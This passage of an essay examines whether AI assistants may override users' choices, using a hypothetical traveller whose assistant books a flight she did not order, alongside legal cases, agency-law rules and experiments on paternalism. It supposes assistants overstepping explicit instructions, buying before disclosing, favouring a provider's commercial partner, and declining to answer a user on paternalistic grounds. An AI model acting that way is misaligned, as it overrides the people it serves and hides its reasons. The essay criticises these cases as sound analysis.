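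The US Supreme Court has ruled on this division in two criminal cases. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), David Barnes wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several arguments in his appeal against convictions for robbery and assault. The lawyer thought most of them were weak and left them out of his brief, though he also submitted a brief that Barnes had written himself. The Court held that Barnes had no constitutional right to make his lawyer press every arguable point. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that good advocates drop weak arguments, which can obscure strong ones. But he accepted that certain fundamental decisions belong to the accused, including whether to appeal.

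Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the right to counsel existed to serve the client's autonomy, though he didn't deny that the lawyer might be the better strategist. He couldn't accept that lawyers were "one of the punishments a person receives merely for being accused of a crime". Justice Blackmun thought lawyers ought, as a matter of ethics, to argue any reasonable point a client insists on, but that the Constitution didn't require it.

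*McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) reached the opposite result. Robert McCoy was charged with killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He said that he had been out of the state and that the police had framed him. His lawyer, Larry English, thought that the evidence was overwhelming and that admitting the killings was the only way to save McCoy's life. McCoy objected furiously and tried to dismiss him, but the trial court said it was too late. English told the jury that his client had done it, and the jury sentenced McCoy to death.

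The Supreme Court voted six to three to order a new trial. Justice Ginsburg wrote that English's objective was to avoid execution, while McCoy's was to maintain his innocence. A defendant might want above all to avoid the shame of admitting that he killed his family, or he might rather risk death for a small chance of acquittal than spend his life in prison. The second possibility resembles Mara's gamble on the last train, with far more at stake. McCoy didn't have to show that the jury would have decided differently, because the wrong was complete once his lawyer took over the decision.

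Justice Alito argued in dissent that English had admitted only that McCoy had killed the victims, and had denied that McCoy had the state of mind needed for first-degree murder. On that description, English was still pursuing an acquittal on the main charge by an unusual means. So the case also shows how easily one can redescribe an objective as a means.

A client's silence also made a difference. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), another lawyer in a capital case explained the same strategy to his client several times. The client neither agreed nor objected, and the Court let the concession stand. The assistant in Version C has no such defence, because it didn't explain anything before it booked.

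Rule 1.2(a) gives a designer little support for version B, even though Mara's objective is the trip and the flight is only a means. The rule requires consultation about means, and the assistant didn't consult her. The ABA's commentary also says that lawyers usually defer to clients about expense, which was Mara's concern. And while training helps a lawyer decide what would persuade a panel of judges, as Barnes's lawyer had to, Mara is already qualified to choose between a cheap flight and a good night's sleep.

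The philosopher David Luban defended some paternalism by lawyers in *Paternalism and the Legal Profession* (1981). He separates a client's wants from her interests and her values. Interests are things useful for almost any purpose, such as money, health and freedom, and values are the reasons for acting that she most closely identifies with. Luban thinks a lawyer may sometimes override a client's wants to protect her interests, but shouldn't sacrifice her values to her interests.

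McCoy's life was an interest, but Luban's view would still protect his insistence on his innocence if it expressed a value, much as Enoch's protects the Christian Scientist's refusal of blood. The Court's rule is simpler because nobody has to find out how deeply McCoy felt. Mara's wish for a cheap ticket gets less protection under Luban's scheme than under the Restatement, since it is probably just a want and sleep bears on her health, though one night's sleep is a small interest. The larger difficulty with Luban's scheme is that the lawyer has to decide which of a client's wishes are deep, usually when the two of them disagree.

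### Doctors and their four roles

A patient's power over her doctor is mainly a veto. He can't perform an operation she refuses, and her consent is valid only if he has told her what matters to the choice. But she can't make him perform an operation he thinks is useless.

Nadine Montgomery, the patient in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), was small and diabetic, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, and explained that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. They may withhold information if disclosing it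 would seriously harm the patient, but not to stop her from making a choice they think is bad for her. The assistant's reason in version C is nearly the same as the obstetrician's.

In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel describe four ideas of what a doctor should do:

- In the paternalistic model, the doctor acts as a guardian. He decides what is best and presents the facts in a way that encourages the patient to agree.
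- In the informative model, he is a technical expert who supplies the facts. The patient already knows her values and chooses.
- In the interpretive model, he is a counsellor who helps her work out what she values, since her values may be unclear or in conflict, and which treatment fits them.
- In the deliberative model, he is a friend or teacher who also discusses which health-related values she ought to hold. He may persuade her but not coerce her.

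They prefer the deliberative model, though they think each model can suit some circumstances. In an emergency, for example, a doctor may have no time to ask the patient.

The interpretive model comes closest to acting on idealized preferences, because the doctor looks for a coherent set of values behind what the patient says. But he then describes these values to her, and she may reject his account. The assistant in version B researches a person's values as the interpretive doctor does, but then behaves like the guardian, who acts first and expects the patient to be thankful later. The Emanuels warn that a busy doctor with little talent for interpretation may impose his own values while believing he is articulating the patient's. An assistant has more time than a doctor, but it may be no better at distinguishing its own values from the user's.

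Correcting facts fits the informative model. If the assistant wanted to suggest that Mara should care less about money, it would have to use the deliberative model and argue with her openly. None of the last three models allows the adviser to decide for a patient who is awake and able to decide for herself.

### Can software be an agent in law?

Legal agency requires both sides to agree. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, which have no legal personality and can't consent to act for anyone. It still predicts that courts would treat such a system as the instrument of whoever deployed it and hold that party bound. In American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates contracts formed by "electronic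 agents", so Mara's ticket could be valid even if no person saw the purchase, but its validity doesn't determine who should pay if she never wanted it.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a related question in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users. JOLT Digest explains that a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop, distinguishing the user's consent from Amazon's. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the appeals court called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found Amazon unlikely to win under the federal law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

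The ruling concerns access to a website when a user has given the assistant a task, so the court didn't have to decide who is responsible for a purchase the user didn't want. If the court's reasoning applied to everything an assistant does, Mara would count as having bought the morning flight in version B, although she had just chosen the other one. Unlike a simple tool such as a hammer, the assistant also predicts what its user would choose on reflection.

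Official guidance has so far dealt more with companies' own software than with assistants their customers use. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses they are responsible for their AI agents' actions in the same way as for their employees', even if another firm designed the software. This covers an airline whose chatbot offers a customer too low a fare. It applies less clearly to an assistant that a customer uses to deal with the airline, though the company supplying the assistant is also a business that must treat its customer fairly.

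*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes several proposals for filling the gap. Some scholars would hold developers or deployers strictly liable, others would treat AI systems as "legal actors" that have duties without being persons, and others would give them limited legal personhood. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats an AI agent's activity as an exercise of the user's own authority as long as it stays within the scope she authorised. It borrows from agency law the idea that a delegate who oversteps that scope violates the relationship, and Version B oversteps it on any reading.

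*Acting with AI* (2026) considers requests such as "arrange a speaking slot", where the user sets only the end and the assistant works out the steps. The paper argues that if those steps turn out to be harmful, high-risk or financially binding, the developer or deployer should be liable because it built a system with so much room to choose. "Arrange my trip" is the same kind of request, so this rule would protect Mara if the assistant booked a suite in version A. It would also give the company a reason to ask her more questions, including some she was hoping to avoid.

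*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests assistants directly against five of an agent's duties, using the record of a negotiation. The assistant must never accept terms worse than the user's current limit, must ask before exceeding its authority, and must keep the user's secrets. The other two checks are whether it makes false claims and whether it keeps going when the other side stonewalls. An agreement that breaches the user's authority doesn't count as a success, however good the terms are. Mara's assistant would fail that test in version B.

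### The European Law Institute's model rules

The most detailed rules for a case like Mara's come from the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules cover AI-driven applications that consumers use to make contracts, but they bind nobody unless a legislature adopts them or the parties write them into a contract. The institute is now drafting standard contract terms based on them, a project scheduled to run until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

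The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 keeps consumers in control by requiring suppliers to include a step where the consumer confirms or can object, or to let her opt out entirely. Article 12 deals with suppliers' conflicts of interest. Under Article 22, an assistant's actions don't count as the consumer's if it departs from what one could reasonably expect.

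Under Article 22, the morning booking in version A would probably count as Mara's, since someone who asks for a trip can expect a flight at a sensible hour. In version D she can expect the assistant to apply her rule, so she would have to accept an honest prediction that proved wrong. In version B she had every reason to expect the late flight, and could say that the morning one wasn't her purchase. A confirmation step before payment would have prevented the problem in both B and C.

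This protects Mara better than apparent authority does, but at the airline's expense. Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented on the rules at the webinar, worried that they could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The airline sold a seat in good faith and couldn't know what Mara had told her software. Tang also doubted that calling assistants "tools" avoids agency law, since the rules give them many features of agents. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some of the obligations might be rigid enough to hinder innovation.

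Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that existing EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on who bears the loss when an assistant does something its user didn't authorise. A consumer must explicitly acknowledge that she will pay, normally by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an assistant can press it for her. Busch, who helped lead the institute's project, suggests treating assistants differently according to whether a human confirms each purchase. Assistants that buy on their own would face stricter design rules, perhaps including "circuit-breakers" that require fresh confirmation above a certain price or for certain products.

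Busch's examples of unauthorised purchases are wrong products, overspending caused by a malfunction, and attacks that feed the assistant malicious commands. In version B, the assistant understood Mara's order, stayed within her budget and worked as its designers intended, so a rule that covers only errors and fraud would miss this purchase. A price threshold would also miss it if the morning fare was below the limit. The test in Article 22, which is based on what the consumer could expect, therefore seems better suited to paternalism.

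### What doesn't carry over to an assistant

Lawyers can decide which arguments to drop partly because they have qualified for the job and can lose their licence. They also owe duties to the court, which has its own interest in hearing a focused appeal. A general-purpose assistant has no licence, and nobody has examined its judgment about sleep. A designer who wants to give it a lawyer's discretion over means would first have to explain what replaces these safeguards.

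Liability also works differently for software. The agent who spent $150 on a courier owes his principal $50, and for worse conduct he could face heavier penalties, including criminal ones. Riedl and Desai point out that such penalties don't deter software. Someone else has to pay. If the company had to compensate Mara whenever she regretted a flight, it would have a reason to overrule her more often, whereas having to pay whenever the assistant departed from a clear instruction would give it a reason to do as she asked.

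Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Kolt notes that what an AI system "knows", and so what it ought to disclose, is an open question. A court could avoid the question by asking what a reasonable human agent would have concluded from the same messages. The assistant's records might make this easier than usual, since human agents seldom write down everything their principals told them.

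The duty of loyalty is the hardest to transfer to AI assistants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists it among the basic duties of any agent and defines it as putting the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. An assistant may have no interests, but the company that runs it does. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the seller has a deal with the assistant's provider. She may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Busch proposes "loyalty by design" obligations for providers and disclosure of any commercial ties that could influence a purchase.

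Idealized preferences make this kind of disloyalty easier to hide. Suppose the airline paid a commission on Mara's morning seat. The assistant could still tell her that she would prefer to arrive rested, and she couldn't check, because nobody can observe an idealized preference. With an explicit order, she can at least compare what she asked for with what she got.

Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. For a human agent, a sentence in the terms of service allowing the provider to favour its partners would probably not meet these requirements.

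Some reformers want to make AI systems fiduciaries, meaning that they would owe their users loyalty. Trustees and agents are both fiduciaries, but only agents have to follow the instructions of the person they serve. A rule that required an assistant to act in Mara's best interests, without requiring it to follow her instructions, would make it something like her trustee, even though no settlor had appointed it.

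## Experiments and usage data on being decided for

If Mara wanted only a good flight, she would lose very little with an assistant that served her interests but ignored her instructions. Philosophers mostly test this idea with invented cases. Economists have run experiments on whether people value deciding for its own sake, and on what they do when they can decide for somebody else. More recently, AI researchers have studied what happens when people hand decisions to software.

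### Whether deciding has value in itself

People often want to keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. In that case, control has only instrumental value to them, and for Mara that value would disappear once the assistant picked better flights than she did. Any remaining value would be intrinsic, like the 3 units she received for choosing for herself in the example based on Harsanyi's sum.

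Someone who refuses to delegate a decision may simply distrust the delegate, so it is hard to tell whether they value deciding for its own sake. A clean test has to keep the outcomes and their probabilities the same and change only who decides. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for measuring this intrinsic value and found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond any instrumental benefit.

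So the 3 in Mara's sum probably shouldn't be zero, though we can't tell from the experiment what it should be for a flight. Some people were outside the large majority, and they might be delighted with an assistant that never asked them anything. And people who value the right to decide may not resent someone who has already made the decision for them and made it well.

People say they want to keep control over software too. For *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) held focus groups with experts and with 26 potential users recruited through a Dutch law faculty. The groups discussed an imaginary assistant that would answer websites' requests for personal data. Participants liked the time it would save, but users didn't want it to decide anything without their approval, and they wanted to be able to override it. None of them had used such an assistant,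 though, and they might feel differently after having to approve many of its decisions.

### People who decide for others

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports experiments in which some participants, the "choice architects", decided which options other participants, the "choosers", would have. The options were payments at different dates. Choice architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this benefited the choosers. They did so even when every payment was delayed, so they can't only have been protecting choosers from the temptation of immediate cash.

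The choice architects behaved as if they wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own aspirations, which Ambuehl and colleagues call ideals-projective paternalism. Their behaviour didn't fit mistakes-projective paternalism, in which people assume that others share their weaknesses. Someone who can't resist biscuits, for example, might keep them out of a shared kitchen because they assume nobody else can either. The choice architects' decisions in the laboratory also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

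Projecting your own preferences onto a stranger can be reasonable if you know nothing about her, because they are some evidence of hers. We can therefore learn more from what people do when they know what the other person wants.

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) offered choosers either €15 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of €20. Choice architects knew the odds, but some choosers didn't. The choice architects could leave the decision to the chooser or impose one of the options, and they earned nothing from the result.

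In the first experiment, with 300 students, choice architects intervened less often the more the chooser knew. In the second, with 600 students, 22 per cent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and 8 per cent when the chooser knew them exactly. Most people therefore left even an ignorant chooser alone. Those who did intervene were much readier to overrule someone like Mara in version E, who doesn't know about the last train, than someone like Mara in version B, who knows what she is ordering.

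One chooser in the second experiment didn't know the odds, but had said what he would choose at several possible odds. Grossmann therefore knew what the chooser would want if he were informed, and told the choice architects. This gave them his idealized preference, at least with respect to information. An architect who wanted to act on it only had to impose the option he would have picked.

Of the 600 choice architects, 188 intervened for him. His informed preference influenced the architects, who were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the €15 if he would have chosen it. But Grossmann couldn't rule out that their own preferences mattered just as much.

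He models the value that a choice architect sees in giving the chooser option z as

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z).

U(z) is 1 if the choice architect prefers z and 0 if she doesn't, V(z) is defined the same way for the chooser, and φ is the weight the choice architect puts on her own taste. A choice architect who acted only on the chooser's informed preference would have a φ of zero. Grossmann estimated φ at 0.29 for the chooser who knew nothing and whose preference nobody had revealed, and at 0.43 for the chooser whose informed preference the choice architects knew. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but they are too imprecise to show that the extra information increased projection (the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.64).

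The choice architect's and the chooser's preferences together don't fully explain which option the architect imposed. When both preferred the €15, 43 of the 54 architects who intervened imposed it. When both preferred the gamble, 11 of the 23 who intervened still imposed the €15. Grossmann suggests that these 11 may have feared feeling responsible if the chooser ended up with nothing.

When choice architects could tell a chooser the odds, about four in five did. Some could also impose an option on the same chooser. Among these, 24 per cent of those who withheld the odds imposed one, compared with 6 per cent of those who shared them. Withholding the odds and imposing an option resembles version C, where the assistant could have told Mara why the morning flight was better but bought it before she could look.

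The participants in these experiments were students making decisions about small sums for strangers. The results show how people intervene, but not how anyone feels about being decided for.

### What projection means for an idealized Mara

Nobody can observe what Mara would book if she were calm and well informed, so somebody has to fill in whatever her record leaves open. The experiments suggest that people will fill it in partly with their own aspirations and partly with whatever seems safe. A designer who thinks sensible people go to bed early will find it obvious that a calm Mara would too. He will also sincerely believe he is doing her a favour, as the choice architects did, so we can infer little from his sincerity about whose preference the assistant is acting on.

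Projection can distort forecasts of what people want as well as decisions made for them. In Grossmann's second experiment, choice architects who preferred the €15 guessed on average that about 76 per cent of informed people would choose it, while those who preferred the gamble guessed 60 per cent. A designer's honest forecast of what travellers want may therefore still reflect his own preferences.

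Software could do better than the students in one way, because a program can apply a formula strictly. If its designers give it Mara's preferences and set φ to zero, it won't add other preferences at the last moment. But the designers still have to choose the conditions that define the ideal Mara, and they can project their own ideals onto her when they do.

A company could check for this by having several designers with different habits set the conditions separately, and running each version on the same user. If the version set by early risers predicts that Mara would choose a morning flight, and the one set by night owls predicts a late flight, the forecast depends on who set the conditions. Agreement would be less informative, because designers at one company may share the same ideals.

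### Handing decisions to a chatbot

The deciders discussed so far have been people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave the user with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. The risk to value judgments arises when users delegate moral verdicts to the assistant, and the risk to actions when they delegate decisions that depend on their values.

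Anthropic found severe cases in roughly 1 conversation in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases, such as asking "should I send this now?", were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the most potential for disempowerment. About 8 per cent of them reached at least the moderate level on some measure, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

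Claude rated the conversations because there were too many for people to read. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test of agreement on a four-level scale. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't track people who seek advice one day and act on it the next.

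The most important point for the question of paternalism is that these users had usually asked for help. They wanted to know what to say to a partner, and Claude wrote the whole message. That is closer to version D, in which Mara asks the assistant to work out what she would choose, than to B or C. The study can show how often people hand over decisions, but it provides little evidence about how they react when an assistant makes a decision they didn't ask it to make.

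Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to her values.

These data are weak evidence that people enjoy handing over decisions and regret it later, though that may be true. The signs the researchers looked for often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who say they regret a message can be expected to rate the conversation poorly. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

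Reducing this kind of reliance can be paternalistic too. In another part of the study, the researchers graded Claude's responses to 360 invented prompts. If a user deferred to it on a question of values, they counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a request for consent or an answer that directed her back to her own values. Suppose Mara asks which flight the assistant would take, and it declines to say on the grounds that she ought to rely on herself more. On Shiffrin's account, this looks like the refusal to help with the shelves. Sharma and colleagues do say that deference is a problem only if it leads people to beliefs or choices that are wrong by their own standards.

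### An assistant that looks for the motive

Mara's assistant is more like Dawn, the system that *Behavior Latticing* tests. Dawn records a person's screen over several days, infers their motives, and suggests things it could do for them. One participant was writing a report and tended to switch between websites when she felt unsure of her work. An ordinary assistant proposed an outline, while Dawn proposed splitting the work into small tasks with scheduled breaks.

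Twelve people rated 140 such proposals for 35 of their own tasks. Half the proposals came from Dawn and half from an assistant that knew only about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the other assistant's. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness, so in this small group the extra attention to people's needs did not make the proposals less useful.

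Nine other people rated the system's conclusions about them. They found these much more revealing than an earlier method's factual descriptions. They also rated the conclusions slightly less accurate, at 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for an assistant that makes suggestions. But participants were judging proposals, and none of them had ordered one thing and received another. We can't infer from a high score for "you might want to fly in the morning" how Mara would feel about finding the morning ticket in her inbox.

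In one of its mistakes, the system noticed that a participant's evenings cooking with friends took time away from his research, and concluded that this was bad for him. He agreed that the two were in tension but not that anything was wrong with that, although he briefly wondered, "do I have a problem?" He cared about both, and the system had added a ranking of research over evenings with friends that wasn't his. If it had then filled his evenings with work, it would have been correcting his ends on the basis of an accurate observation about his time.

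The paper describes a risk of paternalism here and suggests that users could edit the system's proposals or supply a first idea for it to refine. That would also work for flights, since the assistant could propose the morning flight and let Mara change it before paying.

### What a satisfied customer can't tell us

Suppose a company tried version B on thousands of travellers, nine in ten kept the morning flight, and most of those gave the assistant five stars.

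On Shiffrin's account, the assistant could still have been paternalistic despite this, because her conditions for paternalism are either met or not by the time it pays. On Groll's account, later gratitude makes no difference. Bob, the patient in his example, might be very glad of a feeding tube that his doctor had put in against his will, but she would still have ignored his refusal.

Dissatisfaction wouldn't show that the assistant had been paternalistic either. If Mara orders it to book the late flight and then has a miserable night, she may give it one star even though it did what she asked.

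The company could reply that it matters little whether philosophers call the service paternalistic if nearly everyone likes it. This is reasonable as a point about how serious the wrong is, and anyone who thinks a large enough benefit can justify paternalism should take the five-star ratings into account. But the company would be conceding that the ratings don't show whether the service is paternalistic. They are also imperfect evidence of benefit, because some people will have kept the flight out of inertia. In Sharma and colleagues' data, even users who had apparently adopted false beliefs because of a conversation rated it more favourably than average.

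### What better experiments could measure

An experiment could measure how much people mind losing a decision. The company could compare three groups of travellers who end up on the same morning flight: those who picked it themselves, those who confirmed the assistant's proposal, and those who ordered a late flight and were overruled. It could then ask what they would pay to have the next booking handled differently. If the travellers were otherwise alike, the differences between the groups would give a rough idea of what control is worth, which is the quantity V in Harsanyi's sum. The answer might be close to nothing for seats and quite large for messages to one's family, and designers would then know where people most want an assistant to ask first.

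The assistant couldn't use a good estimate of V to decide when it may overrule Mara, because Groll's objection to weighing her order against her other interests would still apply. Even if V were zero, meaning Mara didn't mind who chose her flights, the choice would still be hers, although she would probably be happy to delegate it if the assistant asked.

Experiments can also test how accurate the forecasts are. The studies of medical surrogates didn't test forecasts of what people would want under better conditions. Grossmann's method comes closer, because he asked the chooser what they would do at each of several possible odds. An assistant could predict which flight Mara would take if the last train left before the late flight landed, and someone could then ask her.

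This works when the person lacks a fact, because people can say what they would do if it were true. It is harder when she lacks calm, though one could ask Mara again after a night's sleep. It doesn't work for the greatest possible care or for values she doesn't yet hold, since no experimenter can create those conditions and see what she chooses. Forecasts about missing facts are therefore the easiest to check, and in those cases the assistant can usually just tell her the fact.
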